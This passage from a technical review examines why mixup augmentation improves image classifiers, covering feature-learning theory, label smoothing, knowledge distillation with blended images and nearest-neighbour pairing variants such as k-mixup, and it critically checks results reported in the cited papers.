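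The data models differ too. Allen-Zhu and Li include images that show only one feature at full strength, which is why distillation lowers the test error in their theorem. In *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) analyse mixup on essentially the same data and prove that blending strengthens the network's response to the features it learns. For example, if blending weakens an image's own features by 0.2 and adds 0.2 of foreign ones, the response becomes at least three times as strong. This helps on noisier test images, but accuracy on clean ones is the same as with standard training because the network still learns only one feature per class.

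In their theory, removing part of an image is what teaches the second feature. If a random crop cuts off the wheels, the network has to use the headlights. Cutout, which blanks out a square of each image, works in the same way, and CutMix combines removal with mixing. (Oh and Yun also study these two methods, for problems with two classes, in *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning* (2024).)

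This result covers much milder blends than the midpoint theorem, so the two need not conflict. Li, Pan and colleagues use mixup's hard-label form and assume that the features of the labelled image always outweigh those of the other image. Real mixup breaks that assumption whenever the label belongs to the fainter image, and also at the midpoint, where both images have equal weight. Their theorem therefore describes something closer to input-only mixing than to mixup.

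Their experiments don't fit the theorem especially well either. The table shows accuracy on the ordinary CIFAR-100 test set.

| Augmentation | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | 73.8% |
| Mixup | 67.4% | 75.6% |
| Cutout | 66.9% | 77.6% |
| Random cropping | 69.3% | 77.8% |
| Random cropping and mixup | 71.4% | 79.6% |

Li, Pan and colleagues present mixup's gain as support for their theory. But under their theorem mixup gives no gain on clean images, so the result supports the theory only if ordinary test photographs count as noisy. The last row is better evidence, because adding mixup to cropping gained about two points with both networks, as expected if the two methods improve different things.

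### When the steadiest feature is the wrong one

Mixup can also make a model learn fewer features. *For Better or For Worse?* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2024) proves this for linear classifiers with two classes and shows that label smoothing has the same weakness. The inputs have a low-variance feature, which is nearly identical in all images of a class, and a high-variance feature, which differs from image to image but can separate the classes by a wider margin. The paper compares the low-variance feature to a fixed background and the high-variance feature to the object in front of it.

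Suppose the background has the value 0.1 for cars and −0.1 for trucks, while the object has values between 1 and 3 for cars and between −1 and −3 for trucks. Label smoothing with ε = 0.1 gives the correct class a target of 0.95, and the loss is smallest when the correct logit exceeds the other by log 19, or 2.94. A weight of 29.4 on the background produces this gap for every image. A weight on the object cannot, because the gap would vary between images by a factor of up to three. The smoothed loss is therefore lowest when the model uses only the background. Weight decay favours the object instead, because it penalises a weight of 29.4 heavily and a much smaller weight on the object separates the classes better.

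Theorems 3.6 and 3.7 make this general. Write w_H for the part of the weight vector that acts on the high-variance feature. Under label smoothing with any ε between 0 and 1, the length of w_H is at most proportional to the within-class variance of the low-variance feature. As the background becomes constant, the model stops using the object altogether. The same holds for mixup with any symmetric distribution of λ, apart from one that never blends. For standard training with weight decay, Theorem 3.3 gives

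‖w_H‖² ≥ ½ ‖w‖²

provided that the high-variance feature separates every example by a wider margin. At least half of the squared length of the weight vector then belongs to the object.

The proof for label smoothing relies on the loss being convex, with its minimum at one particular logit. If the outputs for a class spread out around that value, the average loss rises. Hard targets have no such value, but mixup has one for every pair of classes and every λ. All 70–30 blends of a car and a truck have the same target, so ideally the model would give them all the same output.

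Propositions 3.9 and 3.10 extend this argument to any model and any number of classes:

loss ≥ lowest possible loss + C · (average variance of the outputs)

where C is a positive constant. For label smoothing the variance is taken within each class, and for mixup it is taken over blends with the same two classes and the same λ. The bounds apply to deep networks as well, but they concern only outputs. A deep network can produce steady outputs from a constant background or by recognising a car from whichever of its parts are visible, and the bounds don't favour either.

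Chidambaram and Ge tested the linear theory on pairs of CIFAR classes, such as aeroplanes and cars. In the training images, they replaced the red value of the top left pixel with 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other, and left the test images unchanged. They then trained logistic regressions with 20 strengths of label smoothing, up to ε = 0.75, and 20 values of mixup's α, up to 8. Test error was high at every setting, and the weights showed that the models relied on the pixel. With any amount of weight decay, the error was much lower.

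In a second test, a two-layer network with 2,048 hidden units learned to classify MNIST digits on very dark coloured backgrounds, where the colour matched the class. The test set swapped the colours between classes. Label smoothing and mixup again failed at every setting, while weight decay did much better.

The experiments show that mixup and label smoothing don't stop a model from relying on a trivial cue, but they are weaker evidence that either method causes this reliance. The ranges tested for both methods started at zero, which is standard training without weight decay, and that setting apparently failed as well. The sweeps also varied one method at a time, whereas real recipes use mixup and weight decay together, so the results are weaker evidence against mixup as used in practice.

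### How much each feature varies

In the test with attached images, mixup helped networks to ignore a misleading cue, and in the test with the pixel it didn't. The difference lies in how the cue varies. In midpoint mixup's data model, the variance of a car's logit is

Var(βa + (1 − β)b) = (a − b)² Var(β)

This is zero only when a = b, so the model needs both features to keep its output steady. The attached images likewise got fainter as the real ones got stronger. The planted pixel never varied within a class, so a model could produce perfectly steady outputs from the pixel alone. Any use of the photograph would have made them less steady.

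Chidambaram and Ge reconcile their results with the earlier ones in the same way. In the model of Zou and colleagues, the common and rare features are fixed patterns and only the noise varies, so a bias towards low variance favours both features over the noise. None of these theorems implies that mixup favours relevant features. If every X-ray of a disease came from one hospital and carried its stamp, the stamp would vary less than any other feature in the class, and a bias towards low variance would favour it.

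### From two-layer models to large networks

The theorems on linear and two-layer models rest on assumptions that are far from true of any real dataset. The midpoint theorem assumes an input dimension of at least order k^20 for k classes, which is 10^20 for ten classes, though Chidambaram and colleagues stress that they chose such numbers for convenience. Zou and colleagues assume a dimension that grows faster than n⁶, where n is the number of training examples. Both proofs use a fixed λ and compute each training step from all possible pairs of examples, while real training draws a few pairs at random.

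A bigger obstacle is that these models treat a feature as a fixed vector already in the input, which the network only has to detect. A deep network builds its features layer by layer, and a pretrained one may already detect both wheels and headlights before mixup begins. The theorems don't cover either case. They show that mixup can change which features a network learns, and they identify conditions that matter, such as whether two features vary together. But they can't establish how often those conditions hold in photographs or how much of mixup's gain they explain.

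The experiments narrow the gap only a little. The largest network tested with planted cues was a ResNet-18, and Chidambaram and Ge name the small scale of their tests as a limitation. Chidambaram and colleagues note that a direct test on ordinary photographs is difficult because someone would first have to define the features.

Averaging networks is an indirect way to test whether mixup teaches a network nearly all the features of each class. If it does, averaging several mixup-trained networks should improve accuracy less than averaging standard ones. Allen-Zhu and Li found this pattern with distillation on CIFAR-100. Averaging ten standard ResNet-34 networks raised accuracy by 5.2 points, but averaging ten students of that ensemble raised it by only 2.0, presumably because the students had already learned most of the same features. The mixup test would work for networks of any size and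 would not require defining a feature first.

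## What happens when mixup and distillation are combined

If mixup and distillation improve a network in the same way, a network trained with one should gain little from the other. Suppose mixup alone adds 2 points of accuracy and distillation alone adds 3. Using both should then add about 3 points if they share a mechanism, or about 5 if they work independently.

In distillation, mixup can be used to train the teacher or only to train the student. Using it on the teacher tends to harm the student, while using it only on the student tends to help, so the test has to treat the two cases separately.

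### Teachers trained with label smoothing

Work on label smoothing had already shown that a more accurate teacher can produce a less accurate student. Müller and colleagues distilled a ResNet-56 into AlexNet, an older and simpler network, on CIFAR-10. The teacher's accuracy rose as they increased the label smoothing parameter ε, up to 0.6. But the students of these smoothed teachers did no better, and sometimes worse, than an AlexNet trained directly with label smoothing. When the teacher was trained on hard targets, its students beat that baseline at every temperature.

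Their explanation, the tight clusters that smoothing creates, comes from the geometry of the last hidden layer. The network computes the logit for class k as xᵀw_k, where x is the image's vector in that layer and w_k is a vector of weights that acts as a template for the class. The squared distance between the two is

‖x − w_k‖² = xᵀx − 2xᵀw_k + w_kᵀw_k

The first term is the same for every class and the last usually varies little between classes, so a larger logit means a closer template. Equal targets for all the wrong classes therefore push every car close to the car template and equally far from the other templates.

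To measure how much information this erases, they estimated how much the difference between two logits reveals about which training image produced it. With 600 images from two classes, this mutual information can range from 0 to log 600 (6.4). Late in training it was slightly above log 2 (0.69), and label smoothing made it fall faster. At log 2 the logits reveal only the image's class, so a student could learn as much from the hard label.

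Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*, accept that smoothing erases information but argue that this doesn't hurt the student. A student doesn't need to know exactly how much each poodle resembles a tench, a kind of fish, because the two are easy to tell apart. Toy and miniature poodles are hard to tell apart, and in the paper's plots the clusters for these two breeds were tighter and further apart with smoothing. A ResNet-18 student reached 71.8% accuracy on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 teacher trained with label smoothing, and 71.4% with one trained on hard targets. On photographs of 200 bird species, the figures were 78.4% and 77.1%. But the smoothed teacher was itself 1.6 points more accurate on the birds, which could explain the student's whole gain there.

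Label smoothing may also erase less than the plots suggest. Shen and colleagues measured how much a teacher's probabilities vary between images of the same class. For the ResNet-50, label smoothing lowered this variance only from 0.322 to 0.311.

Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues (2022) tried to settle the dispute by varying the distillation temperature in *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility*. The table gives the students' ImageNet accuracy with a ResNet-50 teacher, trained either without label smoothing or with ε = 0.1.

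| Student | Temperature | Hard-target teacher | Smoothed teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1 | 71.5% | 71.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 2 | 71.3% | 68.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 3 | 69.6% | 66.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 76.5% | 77.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 2 | 76.2% | 76.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 3 | 75.4% | 75.8% |

They advise using a smoothed teacher only at a temperature of 1. They argue that a higher temperature raises the teacher's probabilities for similar classes, so the student learns to place the two kinds of poodle closer together, which undoes the benefit that Shen and colleagues describe.

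The ResNet-18 results fit this account well. The ResNet-50 results don't, since the smoothed teacher was better again at a temperature of 3. The account is also hard to reconcile with the experiment that started the dispute, because Müller and colleagues distilled their smoothed CIFAR-10 teachers at a temperature of 1, where there should have been little harm. Temperature probably explains only part of the disagreement.

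### Teachers trained with mixup

Mixup-trained teachers have a similar problem. *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Data Augmentation on Knowledge Distillation* (Das, Massa and colleagues, 2020) found that mixup raised a ResNet-18 teacher's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.2% to 86.8% but lowered its AlexNet student's accuracy from 76.9% to 71.4%. A LeNet student fell from 65.2% to 63.3%, but it did about as badly (63.1%) when the teacher had trained with ordinary cropping and flipping, so the damage to LeNet was not specific to mixup.

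Choi, Jeon and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Role of Mixup in Knowledge Distillation*, tested the effect more thoroughly, with a ResNet-56 student on CIFAR-100 and teachers of 20 to 110 layers. At a temperature of 4, mixup-trained teachers always produced worse students than standard teachers did, even when the mixup-trained teachers were more accurate themselves. With the 110-layer teacher, for example, the student reached 74.98% after standard training of both networks and 73.92% when both had trained with mixup. (This pair of figures changes the student's training as well, but the comparisons that changed only the teacher pointed the same way.)

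They blame excess smoothness, which they measure in two ways. The first is the average entropy of the outputs, which mixup raised. The second is the V-score, which compares clusters in the last hidden layer with the true classes:

V = 2hc / (h + c)

Here h is high when each cluster contains only one class, and c is high when each class stays within one cluster. The V-score is 1 when the clusters match the classes perfectly. Mixup sharply lowered the V-score for five similar classes (baby, boy, girl, man and woman), whose images spread into each other's clusters. Five dissimilar classes, including apple and rocket, stayed well separated.

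Müller and colleagues saw almost the opposite with label smoothing, which packs each class into a tight cluster. Mixup spreads similar classes out, yet both methods can make a teacher worse, so tight clusters can't be the general reason. Softer outputs are a more plausible explanation, since both methods lower the teacher's confidence and a high temperature then flattens its probabilities further. Mixup-trained teachers produced better students when Choi and colleagues lowered the temperature from 4 to 1, which is consistent with this explanation.

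Lost information could still be part of the problem, because scattered features don't guarantee varied outputs. In Shen and colleagues' tests, CutMix reduced the variance of a ResNet-50's probabilities within each class from 0.322 to 0.300, a larger drop than label smoothing caused in the same network. Nobody seems to have measured this for mixup.

Choi and colleagues concluded that training a teacher with mixup helps too little to be worthwhile. In their main experiments, they used mixup to train only the student.

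### Blended images for the student only

Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge distillation*, give the clearest reason to blend images during distillation. They treat distillation as matching a function, so the student should give the same output as the teacher on any image. Even for a blend with no obvious true label, the teacher's output is the right target by definition. The loss is the divergence between the two networks' outputs on the same blended image, with the mixing weight λ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and it uses neither hard labels nor mixup's soft ones.

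Their teacher was a wide 152-layer ResNet with 83.0% accuracy on ImageNet, and their student was a ResNet-50. They compared three procedures:

- The fixed teacher computes its outputs once per image, while the student sees random crops. This student began to overfit after 600 epochs.
- In consistent teaching, both networks see the same random crop. This student kept improving as training got longer.
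- In function matching, both see the same crop after blending with another image. In 1,200 epochs this student matched what consistent teaching reached in 4,800.

Function matching did slightly worse than consistent teaching in short runs, probably because the student had not had time to fit so many unusual images. After 9,600 epochs, the student reached 82.3% accuracy, close to the teacher's.

Beyer and colleagues also used the same long recipe, with its strong mixup, to train a network on labels instead of the teacher's outputs. Accuracy was much lower and the network started to overfit. The teacher's outputs on blended images are therefore much better training targets than the labels, which fits the earlier finding that mixup's targets lack a teacher's information. But this teacher had also been trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection of photographs, so some of its advantage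 comes from data that the label-trained network was not trained on.

The share of images that are blended affects the accuracy of small students. Choi and colleagues divided each network's logits by their standard deviation instead of by a temperature, and then varied the share of each batch that they blended. On CIFAR-100, blending 10% of the images raised the student's accuracy in all 13 pairs of teacher and student. Blending all of them raised it in nine pairs and lowered it in four. On ImageNet, however, a ResNet-18 student reached 71.8% accuracy with full blending and 71.4% with 10%. The same network reached 70.7% with ordinary distillation and 69.8% with no teacher.

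### Adding up the gains

Medina and colleagues provide the figures for the additivity test. Their student is a MobileNet with 2.6 million parameters, and their teachers are four larger networks trained on ImageNet and then on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, the student reached 79.52% with plain training and 81.05% with mixup, a gain of 1.53 points. The last column of the table adds this gain to the result of ordinary distillation.

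| Teacher | Distillation | Distillation on blended images | Sum of the separate gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Large | 82.83% | 86.30% | 84.36% |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.75% | 85.80% | 84.28% |
| ResNet152V2 | 81.97% | 84.10% | 83.50% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 79.63% | 81.10% | 81.16% |

With the three stronger teachers, the combined gain was larger than the sum of the two methods' separate gains. The ConvNeXt-Large student gained 6.78 points, compared with a sum of 4.84. If the two methods had the same effect, the combined gain should have been close to 3.31 points, the larger of the two separate gains.

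The ConvNeXt-Tiny row is a very weak test of whether the gains from mixup and distillation add together, even though they appear to add almost perfectly. The teacher was only 82.0% accurate, about as good as the student, and distilling from it added just 0.11 points. Combining the two methods also gave almost the same result as mixup alone.

Choi and colleagues' data allow a second test, with a ResNet-110 teacher and a ResNet-20 student on CIFAR-100. Accuracy was 69.14% with plain training, 69.42% with mixup, 70.36% with distillation and 70.65% with both. The separate gains sum to 1.50 points, and the combined gain was 1.51. However, mixup alone added less than 0.3 points, or about 30 test images, so the close match could easily be due to chance. The gains also did not add up for two distillation methods that use the teacher's internal features. Adding mixup lowered their accuracy, from 71.00%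 to 70.36% and from 71.03% to 69.25%.

The larger test combines distillation with mixup's blended images but not its soft labels. On CIFAR, Medina and colleagues give the true labels a weight of zero, so the student is trained only to match the teacher's outputs on blended images, as in function matching. The gains in the table therefore come from the images, and they can't show whether mixup's soft labels would add anything to the teacher's.

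### An inconsistent baseline

The mixup accuracy of 81.05% needs some caution. In the temperature comparison it is listed as "Mixup Classic", with an average confidence of 91.2% and an ECE of 0.048. In the main CIFAR-100 results it is listed as the "Baseline", with a confidence of 95.27% and an ECE of 0.1421. The text also describes the baseline inconsistently, as a mixup-only student in one place and a student "trained without mixup supervision" in another.

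The first row, "Mixup Classic", can't be right as printed. ECE is an average of gaps between confidence and accuracy, so it is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and average accuracy. Here that gap is 91.2 − 81.05, or about 10 points, so the ECE must be at least 0.10. The "Baseline" row is consistent with this limit, but its overconfidence of 14 points would be odd for a network trained with strong mixup, which usually causes underconfidence. That row may describe a network trained without mixup.

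The baselines on the other two datasets fail similar checks. On ImageNet, the baseline's ECE of 0.127 is smaller than the 16-point gap between its confidence and accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a network with 96.35% accuracy and 98.63% confidence can't have an ECE above about 0.05, yet the printed value is 0.107. The claim that mixup with distillation reduces overconfidence by an order of magnitude depends on these baselines, so it is unreliable. Comparing against ordinary distillation at the same temperature is safer. Blending lowered the ECE for three of the four teachers, for example from 0.040 to 0.020 with ConvNeXt-Large, and raised it for the fourth, ConvNeXt-Tiny, from 0.031 to 0.036.

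If 81.05% belongs to a network trained without mixup, the effect of mixup alone on this student is unknown, and the last column of the table above is wrong. The comparison between distillation with and without blended images would still hold, because it doesn't use the disputed figure. Blending adds 3.47 points with ConvNeXt-Large as the teacher and at least 1.47 with every other teacher.

### Whether the student becomes more linear than its teacher

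Medina and colleagues think the student gains something from blended images that its teacher doesn't have. A perfectly linear network's output on a blend would be the same blend of its outputs on the two original images. To measure how far a network p departs from this, they use

L(λ) = E [ KL( λp(x₁) + (1 − λ)p(x₂) ‖ p(λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂) ) ]

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they differ.

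Suppose a teacher gives the correct class a probability of 1 for a photograph of a car and for one of a truck. On an even blend of the two, it scores 0 if it gives both classes 0.5, and 0.51 if it gives car 0.9 and truck 0.1. It scores about 3.9 if it recognises neither and gives each class 0.01, or if it recognises only the car and gives car 0.99 and truck 0.0001. The four teachers' average scores peaked at λ = 1/2, ranging from 3.1 for ConvNeXt-Tiny to 4.7 for ResNet152V2, so all of them were far from linear.

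Medina and colleagues divide this score by the entropy of the teacher's output on the blend. Because the ratio exceeds 1 for nearly even blends, they conclude that confusion dominates what the student learns from. This doesn't follow, because a teacher that assigns nearly all its probability to the car has a high score and almost no entropy, so its ratio is very large even though it isn't confused. Their derivation also treats the score as one part of the entropy, but then the ratio could never exceed 1. A confident answer about one of the two photographs may be a useful target, which would make the large gains in accuracy less surprising.

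The students were more linear than their teachers at every λ. The largest difference in score was about 0.5 for the ConvNeXt-Large pair and 0.8 for the ResNet152V2 pair, with higher scores meaning less linear. The ConvNeXt-Large teacher's score peaked at 3.65, so its student still reached a score above 3 and was only slightly closer to linear.

It is also unclear whether mixup causes the student's extra linearity. Medina and colleagues argue that training on blends penalises non-linear behaviour, but on CIFAR their loss only penalises differences from the teacher. A student that minimised it perfectly would be exactly as non-linear as the teacher, so the extra linearity has to come from imperfect imitation. The two networks did differ more on blends than on real photographs, with a divergence of 0.320 against 0.039 for ConvNeXt-Large. But a small network might be less sharp between examples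 however it was trained. To show that mixup made the difference, Medina and colleagues would need the same measurement for a student distilled without blended images, which they don't provide.

A student that imitates its teacher imperfectly can still generalise well. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) reports that students often match their teachers poorly and that making the student larger barely helps. In its experiments, a student distilled with mixup at a temperature of 1 had a lower cross-entropy on test data than the ensemble that taught it, though it didn't have the highest accuracy.

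### Separate mechanisms or more training data

Training on mixup's blended images added two to three and a half points for a student that already had a strong teacher. These gains are evidence that mixup and distillation have different effects, because if their effects were the same, the blended images should have added little.

The evidence would be stronger if each method had first been tuned on its own, because combining two methods that regularise in the same way can also help when one alone is too weak. Medina and colleagues chose their temperature of 2 in tests with blended images and then used it for ordinary distillation, which may have disadvantaged it.

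A more serious difficulty is that a teacher turns every blended image into a new labelled example. The student may benefit simply because it sees the teacher's answers on more pictures, and any other source of pictures might do as well. Wang, Lohit and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes a "Good" Data Augmentation in Knowledge Distillation*, develop this idea. If q_i is the distillation loss on picture i, the variance of the average loss over N pictures is

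Var(q)/N + (2/N²) Σ_{j<k} Cov(q_j, q_k)

Two crops of one photograph have similar losses, so their covariance is high and the second crop adds little. More varied pictures lower the covariance, and the training loss becomes a better guide to the loss on new data. (The proof assumes that all the pictures come from the same distribution as the test data, which blends don't.)

In their experiments, they treat mixup as one source of variety among several, discarding its labels and using the teacher's outputs instead, as they do for flips, crops and cut-outs. By their measure of variety, mixup ranked roughly second, behind CutMix, and students' test losses tended to follow the ranking. For a MobileNet student on CIFAR-100, adding CutMix images raised accuracy from 67.4% to 68.8%. In this case, training four times as long without them gave the same accuracy.

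Still, the kind of image matters as well as the number. *SuperMix* (2020) finds that mixed images helped distillation more than unlabelled images from an outside source. When Beyer and colleagues distilled a classifier of pet breeds using only photographs of food, the student recognised about 30% of the pets, which is far better than guessing among 37 breeds but much worse than when they used photographs of pets. Blends of the training images presumably work well because they are new to the student and still contain the objects it has to recognise.

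## Whether interpolation between nearest neighbours explains the gains

Another explanation for the gains, in which soft targets play little part, is that mixup fills the gaps between neighbouring examples with good new training data. Similar images tend to have the same label, so a blend of two similar images should look realistic and have an accurate label.

People make three different claims about mixup and nearest neighbours. Some say it blends neighbours, which is wrong because it pairs examples at random. Others accept the random pairing but credit the gains to the pairs that happen to be close. The boldest claim is that the trained network classifies a new image by interpolating between the nearest training examples in its feature space.

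### Where the idea comes from

In an introduction to uncertainty methods, Valdenegro-Toro mistakenly describes mixup as "linear interpolation of neighboring instances in feature space". Zhang and colleagues may have caused the confusion by calling the blended examples "vicinal" and the pixel arrays "feature vectors".

Two older methods interpolate between neighbours. One is SMOTE, which Nitesh Chawla and colleagues introduced in 2002 for datasets in which one class is rare, such as fraudulent payments. SMOTE picks a rare example, finds its nearest neighbours within the same class, and places a new example at a random point on the line between it and one of them. Both original examples belong to the rare class, so the new one gets that class's label and no labels are mixed.

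DeVries and Taylor applied the idea to feature space in 2017. According to *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies*, their method takes the representations of an image, c_i, and a same-class neighbour, c_k, and creates the new point c_i + λ(c_k − c_i). It can also extrapolate, which moves the point away from the neighbour. DeVries and Taylor preferred extrapolation because it gives more varied examples. Their preference fits poorly with the view that the benefit comes from filling gaps, since an extrapolated point doesn't lie between the two examples.

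### Why close pairs should be better

The case for close pairs is easiest to state for a smooth function f of the input. Mixup labels a blend as if f were a straight line between the two examples. If the second derivative of f along that line never exceeds M in size, and the examples are a distance D apart, the label's error is at most

½ M λ(1 − λ) D²

For f(x) = x², M is 2. An even blend of 0 and 2 gives the input 1 and the label 2, although the true value is 1. An even blend of 0.9 and 1.1 also gives the input 1, but its label is 1.01. Reducing the distance to a tenth reduces the error to a hundredth. Blends of close pairs are also less likely to coincide with a real example of a third class.

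If accurate labels and realistic inputs are what make mixup work, restricting it to close pairs should preserve the gain and perhaps increase it.

### Neighbour pairing in the original ablation

Zhang and colleagues tested this restriction in the CIFAR-10 ablation that also separated labels from inputs. They found the 200 nearest neighbours of each training image, either within its class or in the whole training set. During training, they blended each image with a random one of these neighbours.

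| Partner | Label | Error, light decay | Error, heavy decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | hard | 5.53% | 5.18% |
| Random (mixup) | mixed | 4.24% | 4.68% |
| Neighbour from any class | mixed | 4.98% | 5.26% |
| Neighbour from any class | hard | 5.43% | 5.48% |
| Neighbour from the same class | hard | 5.45% | 5.52% |

With the better weight decay for each method, random pairing lowers the error by 0.94 percentage points and neighbour pairing by only 0.20. Blending same-class neighbours, the variant closest to SMOTE, gives 5.45%, which is worse than standard training. (All classes in CIFAR-10 are the same size, so this is no test of SMOTE on the problem it was designed for.)

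These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that close pairs produce mixup's gain. In a training set of 50,000 images, a random partner is one of an image's 200 nearest neighbours only once in 250 draws. If those few blends produced the gain, mixing each image only with its 200 nearest neighbours should have helped at least as much as mixing at random, but it removed almost four fifths of the gain.

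However, the test used only one network, one dataset and one number of neighbours. Zhang and colleagues also don't state the space in which they measured distance. They found the neighbours before training began, so they most likely used raw pixels. Distance in pixels is a poor guide to content, because a white car on snow can be closer to a white dog on snow than to a red car on a street.

Judging by the table, many of the neighbours probably belonged to other classes. Mixing the labels lowered the error by 0.45 points with light decay, and it would have made almost no difference if nearly all the neighbours had shared the image's class. The ablation therefore probably tests neighbours that are close in pixel space, and neighbours in a good feature space might do better.

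Neighbour pairing may also have been at a disadvantage because mixing an image with a similar one changes it less. Unless something compensates, the network gets weaker regularisation as well as more accurate labels.

### Blending inside the network

In the same ablation, Zhang and colleagues partly tested interpolation in feature space by blending the internal representations of random pairs of examples at five depths, together with their labels. For each depth, the table gives the error at whichever weight decay worked better and the improvement over the 5.18% error of standard training.

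| Where the blending happens | Lower error | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 4.24% | 0.94 |
| Layer 1 | 4.44% | 0.74 |
| Layer 2 | 4.56% | 0.62 |
| Layer 3 | 5.39% | −0.21 |
| Layer 4 | 5.43% | −0.25 |
| Layer 5 | 5.15% | 0.03 |

The gain from blending disappears from layer 3 onwards, and blending at layer 5 gives practically the same result as standard training. If blending worked by creating meaningful new examples, it should work better at deeper layers, because their representations capture more of what an image shows.

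Layer 1 comes before the first residual block, and in the usual version of this network only a single convolution precedes it. A convolution is linear, so blending its outputs is the same as blending the pixels. The rows for layer 1 and for the input should therefore have matched, and the difference of about 0.2 points between them suggests how much results vary from run to run. Neighbour pairing's advantage over standard training is no larger than this difference.

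At layer 5, only average pooling and the final linear layer remain. Both are linear, so the logits of a blend are the same blend of the two images' logits, and blending there cannot teach the network to behave more linearly. It can still limit the network's confidence. Suppose the car logit is higher than the truck logit by *a* for an image of a car, and lower by *a* for an image of a truck. For a blend of 70% car and 30% truck, the difference is 0.4*a*, and the loss is smallest when this equals log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. That gives an *a* of 2.1 and a confidence of 89% on the unblended car. Blending at this depth therefore acts much like label smoothing, whose best error in the ablation was 5.02%.

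Manifold Mixup (Verma and colleagues, 2018) also blends representations but chooses the layer at random. It has a better reputation than these rows would suggest. In *k-Mixup Regularization for Deep Learning via Optimal Transport*, Greenewald, Gu and colleagues (2021) tested a version that chooses between the pixels and the output of the first residual block. Its best error on CIFAR-10 was 4.26%, against 4.18% for ordinary mixup. As in the ablation, results got worse when they included all the residual blocks or used only the deep ones. In their experience Manifold Mixup also converges more slowly, so 200 epochs may have been too few.

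Other results are more favourable to Manifold Mixup. *SelectMix* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared many variants of mixup on CIFAR-10 with deliberately corrupted labels. With 20% corruption, Manifold Mixup's best accuracy during training was 93.2%, compared with 91.6% for mixup. In the last ten epochs the two were almost level, at 87.5% and 87.0%.

Manifold Mixup usually blends at several depths, including early ones, whereas each row of the ablation blends at only one, so both sets of results can be right. El-Laham and colleagues point out that misleading blends can also occur in feature space, because nothing guarantees that the learned representations are well arranged.

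The rows show only that blending random pairs in feature space doesn't improve on blending them in pixel space. None of them tests blending neighbours in feature space, the method the introduction describes.

### Bringing partners closer

The best evidence for closer partners comes from k-mixup, which Greenewald and colleagues propose. It draws two random groups of k examples and pairs them one to one to minimise the total squared distance. It then blends each pair and its labels as usual. With k = 1, this is ordinary mixup.

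One-to-one pairing differs from nearest-neighbour pairing in an important way. Suppose the first group contains three cars and a truck, and the second contains one car and three trucks. Nearest-neighbour pairing could blend all three cars with the same car. One-to-one pairing has only one car available, so two of the cars have to be blended with trucks. In general, if the examples form well-separated clusters, the number of pairs that cross between clusters is

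½ Σ_i |r_i − s_i|

where r_i and s_i are the numbers of examples from cluster i in the two groups. For ten equally common clusters and k = 16, Greenewald and colleagues' bound puts the expected share of such pairs at no more than 53%, compared with 90% for random pairing. They expect more on real data, where clusters overlap. They also prove that when k is large, the pairs that cross tend to join the closest parts of the two clusters.

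For a fair comparison, they raised α along with k so that blending changed the images by the same average amount. The table shows the lowest test error for each method, averaged over 20 runs.

| Dataset and network | Standard | Mixup | k-mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 5.60% | 4.18% | 4.02% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 3.70% | 3.29% | 2.85% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 18.91% | 18.91% | 18.31% |
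| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 3.37% | 2.93% | 2.78% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 38.50% | 37.58% | 35.67% |
| Speech commands, LeNet | 12.26% | 11.43% | 10.32% |
| Iris (150 flowers), small network | 4.10% | 6.00% | 2.50% |

Closer partners helped in every row. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, random pairing gave 1.42 points of the total 1.58-point gain. On Tiny-ImageNet and the speech commands, switching from random to closer partners helped more than adding mixup with random partners had.

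The DenseNet rows are unreliable. In the original mixup paper, the same DenseNet trained with ordinary mixup had errors of 2.7% on CIFAR-10 and 16.8% on CIFAR-100, both lower than k-mixup's errors here. Greenewald and colleagues' mixup run on CIFAR-100 at α = 1 had an error of 27.8%, so something probably went wrong with that baseline. They also searched over both k and α for k-mixup but only over α for mixup. With k fixed at 16, k-mixup's advantage disappears on SVHN but stays the same on Tiny-ImageNet.

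Greenewald and colleagues also tested nearest-neighbour pairing, matching each image in one group of 16 with the closest image in the other group. On CIFAR-10, the error was 0.09 points higher than with ordinary mixup. They say this is because nearly all nearest neighbours belong to the same class, which leaves few mixed labels and few blends between classes.

That explanation fits their toy datasets but probably not CIFAR-10. If the comparison was with their best mixup result, nearest-neighbour pairing had an error of about 4.27% and kept more than 90% of mixup's gain. Mixing examples within a single class gave no such gain in the 2017 ablation, so many of the nearest neighbours must have come from other classes.

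The two tests of nearest neighbours also paired images at very different distances. In one, the partner was the closest of 16 random images, which is on average about the 2,900th nearest of the 50,000 training images. In the other, the 2017 ablation, the average partner ranked about 100th. This suggests that mixup still works with somewhat closer partners but loses most of its benefit when they are very close.

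### Other ways to favour similar pairs

Local Mixup, from *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality*, keeps the random pairs but multiplies each pair's loss by a weight that depends on the distance between the two examples. The weight can decrease exponentially with distance, or be 1 for close pairs and 0 for the rest. The method reduces to standard training when all pairs of different examples have weight 0, and to mixup when all pairs have weight 1.

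The paper analyses evenly spaced inputs on a line, where each point may blend with its K nearest neighbours on either side. By its formula, the best prediction at a training point gives that point's own label a share of

4 / (K + 3)

The share is 1 at K = 1, a half at K = 5 and under 4% at K = 100. As K grows, the predictions move towards the average of all the labels, so they vary less with the noise in individual labels but fit the true pattern less well. Locality therefore controls the strength of the regularisation, which does not mean that close pairs are the source of the benefit. The best K depends on how noisy the labels are.

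The paper reports higher accuracy than mixup on standard image benchmarks. Greenewald and colleagues object that drawing random pairs and then giving less weight to the distant ones leaves few useful blends between clusters.

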